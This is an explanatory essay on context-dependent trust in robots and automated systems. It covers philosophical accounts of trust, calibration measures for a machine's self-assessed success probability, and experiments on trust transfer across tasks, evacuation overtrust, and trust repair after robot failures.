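# Context-dependent trust and whether a machine can predict its own performance

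## What does it mean to trust an agent in a context, and when is that trust well placed?

Context-dependent trust is trust that varies with an agent's task and the conditions in which the agent performs it. A person may let a robot carry plastic bottles but not wine glasses, or let an automated car drive in daylight but take the wheel back when it starts to snow. Philosophers have studied this kind of trust mostly between people. Engineers and psychologists began studying it as pilots, ships' crews and plant operators came to share their work with machines, and have focused mainly on when a person should leave a job to the machine. More recently, researchers have studied whether the machine can help with that decision by estimating its own chance of success, which they call self-assessment.

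Everyday talk does not clearly separate task, context, trust and reliance. The *task* is what someone asks the agent to achieve, with a standard for success. The *context* is the conditions in which the agent does it, such as the weather, the objects, the people nearby, the time limit and the stakes. *Trust* is a person's attitude that the agent will do a given task in a given context, where the person stands to lose if it does not. *Reliance* is the act of leaving the task to the agent.

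Too much trust and too little trust both do damage. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review and the source of much of the field's vocabulary, describes Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call inappropriate reliance *misuse* and the rejection of capable automation *disuse*.

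A general call for more trust makes little sense, because people can trust the wrong person. In *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) makes this point with the example of people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. The sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and no one else, which requires judging each case. According to a summary of O'Neill's work for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, this judgement requires some sense of the other party's competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters".

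### Trusting someone to do something

Philosophers usually describe trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B to do X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes this formula from Russell Hardin and adds two variants, in which A trusts B with some valued thing or within some domain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out that you might trust your neighbour to water a plant while you are away, but not to look after your daughter. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) describes a person who trusts a dermatologist friend to take out their wisdom teeth. The friend may be an excellent doctor, and the mistake is only in what the person trusts them to do.

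People also say they trust someone with no task in mind. This is two-place trust (A trusts B). The majority view is that it is built up from three-place trust. Katherine Hawley, for instance, analyses it as relying on someone to fulfil whatever commitments they may have.

A minority thinks the order is the reverse. Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, argues that the task-free attitude comes first and that trusting someone to do a particular thing usually follows from it. He notes that "X trusts Y" cannot mean that X trusts Y to do everything, because trust always has limits, and no fixed list of tasks seems to capture its meaning either. He also points out that if you stop trusting your partner in general, you distrust them, whereas you can fail to trust your mechanic to deliver the mail without distrusting the mechanic. Many readers will find the example of infants most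 persuasive. A baby trusts its mother, and it is hard to believe that the baby has a view of her commitments or of what she will do about them. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton object on similar grounds, comparing trust to love and friendship. Nobody explains Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for some particular thing about her. Karen Jones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, describes a "basal trust" that terror often undermines and that three-place accounts leave out.

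Noonan (2021), in *No Trust is Hybrid*, answers Faulkner point by point. Faulkner had assumed that three-place trust combines an attitude with an act of reliance, which would make it a poor foundation for a pure attitude. Noonan's counterexample is a shopkeeper whom you trust to deliver reliably to customers, although you never buy anything there. You have an attitude about a specific task without any act of reliance. Noonan thinks the context supplies the missing list of tasks, so "I trust my son" means that I trust him over some significant range of things, such as giving me a lift. Noonan treats the infant's trust as a plain expectation that its mother will do certain things, much like a dog's expectation of breakfast. This last reply is the weakest because it keeps the three-place form only by making the infant's trust simpler than trust between adults, which is close to what Faulkner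 wanted to show.

*Trust within Limits* makes "X trusts Y in domain D" the basic notion, where a domain is wider than a single task and narrower than the whole person. This notion fits machines well, but the relation has to include the conditions as well as the task, because a robot may be good at making a delivery in dry weather and poor at making the same delivery in rain. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds philosophy and psychology in agreement that one party may trust another in one situation and not in the next.

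The dispute about priority matters less than it seems when we ask whether trust is well placed. Faulkner may be right about which attitude comes first in the mind, and people clearly form an overall impression of a machine. But a robot's success rate is defined only for a particular mix of jobs and conditions, so a general impression can be accurate only about some such mix.

### Reliance, and the matter of good intentions

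Trust also differs from reliance. If a chair you rely on collapses, you may be hurt and annoyed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, distinguishes trust from mere reliance by whether a person is open to betrayal or only to disappointment. Philosophers disagree about what turns reliance into trust. For Annette Baier, the person who trusts counts on the other to act out of goodwill and not from habit or fear. For Hawley, the difference is commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you live on the leftovers, you rely on the colleague, but nobody owes you an apology on a day when there are none. The colleague would owe you one if they had promised to feed you.

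On either account, it is doubtful that anyone can trust a robot in the full sense. *Limits of trust in medical AI* draws this conclusion about diagnostic systems, arguing that on many accounts of trust between people, accuracy alone does not make a system something one can trust. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses a more permissive proposal by Simion and Kelp, on which artefacts have functions, functions bring norms, and an artefact is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet those norms.

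The engineering literature mostly uses a thinner notion of trust, close to what Faulkner elsewhere calls predictive trust, which is relying on someone to do something and believing they will do it. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* criticizes the thin view, found in Diego Gambetta's work, that trust is a subjective probability that someone will perform an action. It objects that if any motive will do, calling a person trustworthy with respect to an action means only that the person is apt to perform it, so the word explains nothing. The objection is strong for trust between people, but it loses most of its force for a machine without motives, because how apt the machine is to do this job in these conditions is what its user needs to know.

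Good intentions still matter to some extent. Trusting a person to do something means believing that they are both able and willing to do it. A widely used scheme from organisational research, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, keeps ability and divides willingness into integrity and benevolence. Lee and See adapt these to machines as performance, process and purpose. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within their intent. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) notes that ability carries over reasonably well, while benevolence and integrity fit poorly with software that is not an agent. Still, a user who knows that a delivery robot's makers designed it for pavements has reason to doubt it on a staircase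 before it has failed on one.

D'Cruz observes in *Trust and Distrust* that a doubt about competence can stay local, so I may distrust you with the wiring in my house but not with the plumbing. A doubt about goodwill tends to spread, because someone indifferent to my welfare is a risk in nearly every context. But a doubt about competence can spread too. Suppose you offered to do the wiring and I think you were wrong to offer. I now doubt your judgment of your own limits as well as your skill with wiring, so I doubt you with the plumbing too. This matters especially for machines, because an agent that misjudges what it can do gives people a reason to discount all its offers.

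Trust and reliance do not always go together in practice. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Hieronymi describes a similar case between people, using a drama-class exercise in which one person falls backwards for the others to catch. Someone who believes they will catch her trusts them fully, but someone who doubts it may still entrust herself to them for the good of the group, and an observer would see the same fall in both cases.

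### How well trust fits: calibration, resolution and specificity

This gap between attitude and act is why Lee and See define trust as they do. Earlier writers had variously made it an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or a kind of behaviour. Lee and See adopt a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They place trust at the second step. Anyone who places it at the end of the chain will mix up its effects with those of workload or of the operator's confidence in their own skill. Trust, on their definition, is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals", where the situation is one "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent may be a person or a machine. (Later papers sometimes credit them with the willingness-to-be-vulnerable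 definition, which is nearer to that of Mayer and colleagues.)

They then describe three ways in which trust can fit, or fail to fit, what the automation can do.

Lee and See define *calibration* as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". Trust that exceeds capability is over-trust, which may lead to misuse. They call trust that falls short of capability distrust, but under-trust is clearer, because philosophers take distrust to involve suspicion, and someone may underrate a machine without being suspicious of it. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for measuring such mismatches while a system runs, subtracts the estimate of the system's trustworthiness from the estimate of the person's trust. A difference above some tolerance counts as over-trust, and one below the negative of that tolerance counts as under-trust. Riskier settings call for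 a smaller tolerance.

*Resolution* is "how precisely a judgment of trust differentiates levels of automation capability". It is poor when capability swings widely and trust barely moves.

*Specificity* concerns what exactly a person trusts. With high functional specificity, trust reflects the abilities of particular functions and modes, as when a driver trusts a car's lane-keeping but not its parking. With low functional specificity, it reflects the abilities of the system as a whole. With high temporal specificity, trust follows capability from moment to moment, while with low temporal specificity it reflects only long-term changes. Lee and See treat changes of context as a matter of temporal specificity. When it begins to rain and the machine gets worse, a person with high temporal specificity immediately trusts it less.

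Researchers do not always measure what these definitions call for. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that much empirical work still relies on one global trust score, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability under the conditions users face. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds that studies often use the same measure, such as how many times a person follows the machine's advice, for both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. It also cites a stricter standard, under which trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, a person's trust in a trustworthy robot is unwarranted if it comes from the robot's friendly shape. A separate experimental literature tests whether people's trust varies from one task to another.

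### A delivery robot in the rain

A small invented example shows what these differences are worth. A shop has a delivery robot. In dry weather, which covers 80% of jobs, it succeeds 95% of the time. In rain, the other 20%, it succeeds 60% of the time. A successful delivery is worth 1 to the shop, and a failure, with its ruined goods and angry customer, costs 3. The shopkeeper can also deliver by hand, which after the cost of the trip is worth 0. Over 100 jobs the figures come out like this:

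| Weather | Jobs | Successes | Failures | Value of relying on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80 | 76 | 4 | 76 − 12 = 64 |
| Rain | 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 − 24 = −12 |
| All | 100 | 88 | 12 | 88 − 36 = 52 |

If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, relying on it yields *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3, on average. This is positive only when *p* is above 75%. The robot's overall success rate is 88%, so a shopkeeper who knows only that figure will send it out every time and earn 0.52 a job. A shopkeeper who sends it out only in dry weather earns 0.64 a job.

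The threshold depends on the stakes, not on the robot. If a success gains 1, a failure loses *L* and delivery by hand gains nothing, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*). If *L* were only 1, the threshold would be 50% and the robot would be worth sending out even in the rain. If *L* were more than 19, as it might be for a parcel of medicine, the threshold would be above 95% and the shopkeeper should keep the robot at home in any weather. This is one reason to count stakes as part of the context.

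Errors in trust do harm only when they change what a person does. Suppose the shopkeeper's trust is an expected success rate. A shopkeeper who expects 90% in dry weather and 80% in rain has an average expectation of 88%, which is exactly right, and would look perfectly calibrated on a questionnaire that asked for one overall rating. But this trust has poor resolution, because it changes by 10 points between dry weather and rain while the robot's ability changes by 35. Since 80% is still above the 75% threshold, the shopkeeper sends the robot out in the rain and the shop earns 0.52. A second shopkeeper, after one disastrous afternoon in the rain, expects 70% in all weather, and so never uses the robot and earns nothing from it. A third expects 99% in dry weather and 50% in rain. Both numbers are wrong, but each is on the correct side of the threshold, so this shopkeeper earns the full 0.64.

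The outcome of one delivery shows little about whether trust was well placed. In every hundred deliveries, four dry jobs fail although the shopkeeper was right to rely on the robot, and twelve wet ones would succeed although relying on it would have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which goes to an agent that is in fact trustworthy. A shopkeeper who has seen a month of dry deliveries, and has no reason to suspect that water matters, may be justified in sending the robot out on the first wet morning, but the trust is not well-grounded because the robot is unreliable in the wet.

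### Judging an estimate

The shopkeeper wouldn't have to learn this if the robot could report its chance of success before each job. Those reports also need to be judged, and the two main standards resemble Lee and See's first two, but apply to the robot's estimate instead of the person's attitude.

Estimates have good *calibration* if their stated probabilities match success rates, so that 80% of the attempts rated at 80% succeed. They have good *discrimination* if they rank successes above failures. A robot that succeeds at 88% of its jobs and reports "88%" before each one is well calibrated, but it has no discrimination because it gives the same estimate for the jobs that will succeed and the jobs that will fail. The shopkeeper can't tell from its estimates whether today's job is more or less likely to succeed than any other.

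Its calibration also depends on how often it rains. In a season when half the jobs fall in rain, the overall success rate drops to 77.5%, and the constant report of 88% is overconfident by 10.5 points. A robot that reports 95% in the dry and 60% in the rain would still be calibrated, as long as its success rate in each kind of weather stays the same.

Three scores are common in the research. *Expected calibration error* measures only calibration. Attempts are grouped by similar estimates, and the score is the average gap between each group's mean estimate and its success rate, weighted by group size. Zero is perfect. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.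 The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it.

Here are the scores of three versions of the robot, in the original mix of weather, with the value per job to a shopkeeper who sends it out whenever the report is above 75%:

| Report | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Value per job |
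|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% always | 0 | 0.50 | 0.106 | 0.52 |
| 95% dry, 60% rain | 0 | 0.77 | 0.086 | 0.64 |
| 99% dry, 80% rain | 0.072 | 0.77 | 0.095 | 0.52 |

The third robot ranks jobs exactly as well as the second, because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, and its Brier score is better than the first robot's. But its reports are worth no more to the shop than the first robot's constant report, because its estimates for rain are too high and exceed the threshold. The shopkeeper could fix this by learning to discount the third robot's reports. Discounting wouldn't help with the first robot, because it reports the same estimate for every job.

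Even the second robot's AUROC is well below 1. It can use only the weather to predict success, so it cannot pick out the four dry jobs in eighty that will fail or the twelve wet jobs in twenty that will succeed. A robot that predicted the outcome of every job correctly would bring the shop 0.88 a job. The gap between 0.64 and 0.88 comes from differences between jobs in the same weather, such as a blocked pavement or a badly packed box. How much of that gap a better estimate could close depends on whether the robot can detect such things before it sets out.

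## Why do people trust the same agent for one task and not another?

If people's trust had high specificity, in Lee and See's sense, it would vary with a machine's ability from one function to the next. The fullest test of whether it does is *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), in which Soh, Xie and colleagues in Singapore studied how watching a robot do one task changes people's trust in it to do another.

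They recruited 32 people with an average age of 24 and ran the same experiment in two settings. In the household setting, a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, worked live in a laboratory laid out like a studio apartment. In the driving setting, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car. Each setting had 12 tasks in two categories. The Fetch robot either picked up and placed objects, such as a plastic cup, an apple or a glass cup, or navigated the room, for example by going to the door or following a walking person. The car either parked or drove through lane merges, T-junctions and roundabouts, with or without other traffic.

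Participants sorted the 12 tasks into four groups of three, by category and by their own judgment of difficulty. They rated their trust in the robot for three of the tasks on a scale from 1 to 7, watched it attempt two tasks from one group, and then rated their trust for the same three tasks again. Some participants saw two successes and others saw two failures. Of the three rated tasks, one came from the same group as the tasks they had watched, one from the same category but the other difficulty level, and one from the other category at the same difficulty level. Soh and colleagues scripted mild failures, in which the gripper missed the object or the car stopped short of the parking space, so that participants would not lose all trust in the robot.

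After the demonstrations, participants trusted the robot with other household tasks in the same category about as much as with the task they had watched. The average difference was 0.28 points, compared with 1.78 points for a task in the other category. The demonstrations also changed trust more within a category than across categories, but they had some effect across categories too, so people trust a robot a little less to navigate after it fails to pick up a can. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because the can was shaped much like the bottle she had just seen it handle.

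Participants who saw successes also seemed to extend their trust more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving setting, their trust in an easier task differed from their trust in the watched task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. The household results show the same pattern, although the paper's text appears to assign the two means to the wrong conditions. After failures, participants seemed to extend their doubt more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but this result was not statistically significant.

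The asymmetry is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because it is based on the gap between two ratings after the demonstration, and people are likely to rate easy tasks higher even before it. Suppose someone gives an easy lane merge 6 and a busy roundabout 4, and a success adds one point only to the task they watched. After a success at the roundabout, the merge is at 6 and the roundabout at 5, a gap of 1. After a success at the merge, they are at 7 and 4, a gap of 3. The gaps differ even though no trust transferred between the tasks. The finding about similar tasks doesn't have this weakness, because it also holds for the change in each rating.

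Soh and colleagues also gave participants Muir's questionnaire, an established measure of general trust in a machine. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in a task of the same category and difficulty as the ones participants had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in a task from another category. Squaring these correlations shows that the general score accounts for nearly nine tenths of the variation in trust in the first case, and a quarter to just over a third in the second. People's ratings of their general trust in a robot therefore seem to largely reflect what they last saw it do.

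People also differ in how readily they trust a robot before it has done anything. This is *dispositional trust*, and some participants said that they gave the robot the benefit of the doubt. Those with more experience of robots started out more trusting, though the statistical support for this was weak. Soh and colleagues contrast disposition with *situational or learned trust*, which comes from dealing with the particular agent. However, some of the variation between tasks was situational without being learned, because participants trusted the robot with tasks that looked simple. They learned the rest by watching the robot.

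The experiment was short. Each person saw two demonstrations per setting and reported an attitude toward the robot, but never had to trust it with anything they valued.

### Trust as a function over tasks

Many earlier mathematical models represented a person's trust as a single number that rose when the agent succeeded and fell when it failed, whatever the task. Soh and colleagues instead represent trust as a function that takes a description of a task and returns a trust level between 0 and 1, the probability of success that the person expects.

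The version that is easiest to follow uses a *Gaussian process*, a standard statistical tool for learning an unknown function from a few observations. Behind each trust level stands a hidden score *f*(*x*) for the task *x*. The higher the score, the more capable the person thinks the robot is at that task. The person is unsure of these scores, so each one has a bell curve of possible values, and each pair of scores has a covariance, which fixes how much news about one task changes the estimate for the other. The covariance comes from a *kernel*:

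*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−(*x* − *x*′)ᵀ **M** (*x* − *x*′))

The kernel is 1 for identical tasks and falls towards 0 as the tasks grow less alike. The matrix **M** sets how much each difference between tasks counts. Soh and colleagues fitted **M** to the participants' ratings, so the kernel measures how similar the tasks seem to people.

A higher score makes success more likely, but the outcome is still noisy, so a capable robot can fail. After each outcome, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the scores under which that outcome was likely, and the covariances extend the update to other tasks.

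One step can be worked by hand. Take a person with no opinion of the robot, whose hidden scores all have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise variance also be 1. Trust in every task is then 0.50. The robot now succeeds once. For a task whose kernel with the observed task is *k*, the new trust is

½ + arcsin(*k*/2)/π

This follows from defining a success as score plus noise being above zero. For each task this sum has variance 2, and the sums for two tasks have covariance *k*, so their correlation is *k*/2. The formula is the standard result for the probability that one of these sums is positive, given that the other is. A failure changes the probability by the same amount in the opposite direction.

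| Task | Kernel | Trust before | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Similar task | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Dissimilar task | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

A single-number model uses the same trust value for every task. If that value changed to 0.67 after the success, it would be 0.67 both for picking up a lemon and for following a person.

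In this form, the model treats easy and hard tasks the same way. Soh and colleagues tried two remedies. One gives tasks that seem hard a lower starting score. The other seeds the model with *pseudo-observations*, which are imaginary past experiences of robots succeeding at some tasks and failing at others. With either remedy, success at a hard task raises trust in an easy one more than the reverse, even though the kernel is symmetric. Suppose the starting mean is +1 for an easy task and −1 for a hard one, which puts trust at 0.76 and 0.24, and the kernel between them is 0.8. A success at the hard task raises trust in the easy one from 0.76 to 0.90, but a success at the easy task raises trust in the hard one only from 0.24 to 0.29, because the person expected that success and learns little from it.

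The neural variant drops the assumption that people follow Bayes' rule. A recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next, compresses everything the person has seen the robot do into a list of numbers. Another network turns the task description into a list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum to a trust level between 0 and 1. This variant can learn whatever pattern of updating the data contain, but its updates are hard to interpret. A hybrid keeps the Bayesian update and adds a correction from a small neural network.

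Soh and colleagues tested the models on new people by holding back a tenth of the participants at a time from training, and on new tasks by holding back all ratings of one task. The scores below are the average gap between predicted and reported trust on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better. Most have a standard error of about 0.01.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New task, household | New task, driving |
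|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Gaussian process with pseudo-observations | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Plain Gaussian process | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Single number, updated after outcomes | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

Modelling tasks separately improves predictions of trust, but by less than half a point on the original seven-point scale. For new people, the plain Gaussian process does hardly better than a single number, and the clear improvement comes from adding the pseudo-observations. Much of what a single number misses is therefore people's prior opinion of which tasks are hard for robots. The similarity between tasks helps more when the model has to predict trust in a task that wasn't in its data.

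The hybrid model did best on average, and its neural correction was sometimes large when the Bayesian update was close to zero. Soh and colleagues conclude that people's trust is not purely Bayesian. But removing the Bayesian part made the predictions worse, possibly because 32 people did not provide enough data to learn the whole pattern from scratch.

### Where the function goes wrong

The model depends on its task descriptions. Soh and colleagues described each task by averaging numerical representations of the words in its name. These representations capture the similarity between a banana and a lemon, but not physics. After a robot had avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model reasonably estimated a person's trust in it at 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana", but it also estimated trust at 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". Richer descriptions, perhaps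 drawn from images, could fix this without changing the method. They could also include the surroundings, so that delivery in dry weather and delivery in rain become two points in the same space, but the experiment did not vary such conditions.

A deeper limit is that the model describes what people believe about a robot, not what the robot can do. CLeAR NUS, Soh's laboratory, gives the example of Bob, whose predicted trust in a robot to follow a person is 0.64. After Bob watches some difficult navigation, the figure rises to about 0.90, though the robot hasn't changed. Whether Bob is now better calibrated depends on whether robots that navigate well also follow people well, and the kernel has no information about that. People may see a glass cup and a plastic cup as nearly the same, while a robot whose depth camera misreads transparent surfaces fails only with the glass one. Each success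 with the plastic cup would then increase their over-trust in the robot with the glass one. The model can still help a robot identify where people are likely to misjudge it, provided the robot has a separate estimate of its real ability for comparison.

Soh and colleagues also assume that robots do not deceive and that trust is about competence. The second assumption leaves out cases in which a machine can do the job but may do it in a way the person dislikes. A passenger might think a self-driving car can handle traffic and still object to how it trades safety against speed.

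To study this in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues had 400 people play an online game with a simulated drone. In a searching task, the drone chose between two places with different weather and different numbers of targets, unless the participant gave up points to take over. The researchers varied how capable the drone was and how much risk it took. In rain, a capable drone succeeded 83% of the time and a poor one never did. Participants saw the outcomes of five rounds of searching, then decided whether to delegate two new tasks, whose outcomes they didn't see. Mapping required the same skill as searching, which was taking photographs in bad weather, but the drone had to choose between wide coverage and accuracy. Fire-fighting required a different skill, but the drone again had to choose between a safer option and a riskier one.

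If capability and intention are separate beliefs, each should carry over to the tasks where it applies. Participants' estimates of the drone's capability shifted by 0.14 between searching and mapping and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their estimates of its appetite for risk shifted by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for fire-fighting. As expected, beliefs about capability carried over better to mapping and beliefs about risk carried over better to fire-fighting, though the differences are small, especially for capability. Overall trust showed no significant difference of this kind, so measuring it alone would have missed both effects.

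Both beliefs also mattered when people decided whether to delegate. Participants who preferred the risky option were more likely to delegate to a drone they thought was a risk-taker, and cautious participants were less likely to. A statistical model that predicted delegation from overall trust alone did clearly worse than one that also included capability and intention, and about as badly as one that left out only intention. One explanation is that participants wanted different things done. "Find as many targets as you can" and "find some targets without losing the drone" have different standards for success, so the same drone in the same storm can deserve one person's trust and not another's.

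Half the participants believed that another person, not a robot, was choosing the drone's destinations, although the same software made the choices in both groups. These participants reported more trust than the rest but did not delegate significantly more often.

### Following a robot through smoke

People's reliance on a robot matched its past performance much less closely in experiments where robots guided them out of buildings. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes several years of this work. The researchers started from a simple theory that people weigh what they would lose if the robot failed by how likely it is to fail, and follow it only if they are willing to take the resulting risk. Under this theory, people should stop following a robot that has just got lost.

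In computer simulations, online participants went through a maze with a guide robot and then chose whether to use it again in a second maze. When the researchers presented the maze as an emergency, with 30 seconds to get out alive, one bad trip with the robot reduced decisions to follow it by 50%. When a cash bonus was at stake instead, the reduction was only 30%, even though participants said they had lost trust in the robot. Some explained that a poor guide was better than none.

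The team then tried it with a real robot in a real building and published the experiment in 2016 as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech's account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot, now brightly lit, stood outside and pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back, away from the marked doorway through which everyone had come in.

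Of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail, 27 followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not seen it fail. One of the researchers, Paul Robinette, went further at the time and said that all the volunteers had followed it. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some went where it pointed, towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

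There are several possible explanations, and the experiment does not show which is right. Perhaps the volunteers saw no link between the robot driving in circles and whether it knew the way out, which would be a case of trust with very high specificity. Most of them had noticed the earlier mistake, though. Some did not feel in danger because they knew they were in an experiment. Georgia Tech's researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may shift responsibility onto the machine. Danger alone does not explain the result, because in the simulations an emergency made people more sensitive to the robot's mistakes than money did. But the simulated danger was only on a screen, and the real experiment also used different volunteers and a physical robot in the corridor, so it is unclear which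 difference mattered.

It is also doubtful that the volunteers trusted the robot. When asked, 81% said that following it meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this from what they had just done. In the researchers' own theory, trust requires seeing an alternative, and many volunteers had not noticed the exit sign, so they may have relied on the robot without forming any view of it. Wagner and colleagues mention another study in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the fifteen people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, thirteen let it in.

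Later work suggests that people do not always follow a robot. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a virtual evacuation in which 75% of participants followed a robot that offered to lead them all the way to an exit. That fell to 60% if the robot had made a mistake earlier, 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and under 12% if both were true. When robots stood still and pointed people on from one to the next, only 27% followed even in the best case. In this experiment, the robot's record affected whether people followed it, but the behaviour of other people and the way the robots guided them had larger effects. Wagner reports mixed results from attempts to confirm simulation findings with physical robots.

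### Attention and apologies

A robot can also gain trust for a task through behaviour that does not affect its performance. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students took turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for coded cubes. A hidden operator controlled the dog. For some students the dog found useful cubes, and for others it mostly failed. Separately, the researchers varied how attentive it was. The attentive dog followed the student, danced when they found a good cube and hung its head when they did not, while the inattentive dog stayed where it was.

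The students then solved nine visual reasoning puzzles. Before answering each one, they saw the dog's suggested answer, which was wrong in five. Students copied the wrong answers less often if their dog had been incompetent and inattentive than if it had been incompetent but attentive. They copied the incompetent but attentive dog about as often as the dogs that had found the cubes. This effect on behaviour was only just statistically significant, but the same pattern was much stronger in a questionnaire about the dog's reliability. Some students inferred ability from attention. One said the dog's responsiveness "shows how sophisticated it is".

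This is hard to explain if trust spreads by similarity. Looking for cubes has little in common with abstract puzzles, so the dog's record in the search should hardly have mattered for the puzzles, and a happy dance is no evidence of ability at either task. Manor and colleagues did not include a second task that resembled the search, so trust may still have carried over less to the puzzles than it would have to a similar task. But their result does show that trust depends on more than the outcomes people have seen. The Singapore model cannot account for the dance's effect, because in that model trust changes only when the robot succeeds or fails.

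The type of task seems to matter less once people have seen the robot attempt both. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. In one it delivered foam bricks, and in the other it went to count how many were left. In each task the robot succeeded, then failed, then showed a sad face and apologised. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, went like this:

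| Task | After success | After failure | After apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 |

Trust in the agent never differs by more than four points between the two tasks, while a failure lowers it by about 20. This is compatible with the findings of Soh and colleagues, whose participants had to guess about tasks they had not seen. Naderi's participants saw a success and a failure in each task, so they had the same evidence about both.

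After the apology, participants regained 44% of their lost trust in the robot in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task, although it had become no better at either. Ratings of its friendliness and communication recovered most, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. Every participant received the apology, so some of the recovery might have come with time anyway.

Such studies may conflict partly because they measure different things and call them all trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles and found that ten did not define trust. A change in how people rate competence does not necessarily come with a change in whether they delegate a task or walk down a smoky corridor.

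### One model for every context?

In *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024) at Delft University of Technology go further. They argue that contexts vary so much that no existing model of trust fits them all, and that researchers should stop looking for one that does. They are mainly interested in how a machine should trust its human teammates, but the argument also applies to how people trust machines.

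They distinguish a teammate's hidden qualities, such as ability, benevolence and integrity, from the visible signs that reveal them. Which qualities matter and which signs are available both depend on the task and the team. The relevant features of the task include whether the work is physical or mental, how much of it there is, how critical and urgent it is, how far people can plan it, how much the teammates depend on each other, and what follows from success or failure. Those of the team are how long it will last, who is in it, whether its members share the same information and location, who ranks above whom, and how they communicate.

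Their two running examples are an assembly line and a search for survivors after a disaster. Assembly-line work is predictable and colleagues have months to judge each other, though ability may be the only quality they need to judge. Rescuers may have to make moral choices, so integrity could matter more, but they may have met only an hour ago. They have to rely on *swift trust*, which people form immediately from first impressions and reputation and correct later. Urgency can also change whether you accept someone's help without changing how much you trust them. When time is short, you might let someone you would not otherwise have asked carry an injured person, because refusing their help would be riskier. The maze participants who preferred a poor guide to none reasoned similarly.

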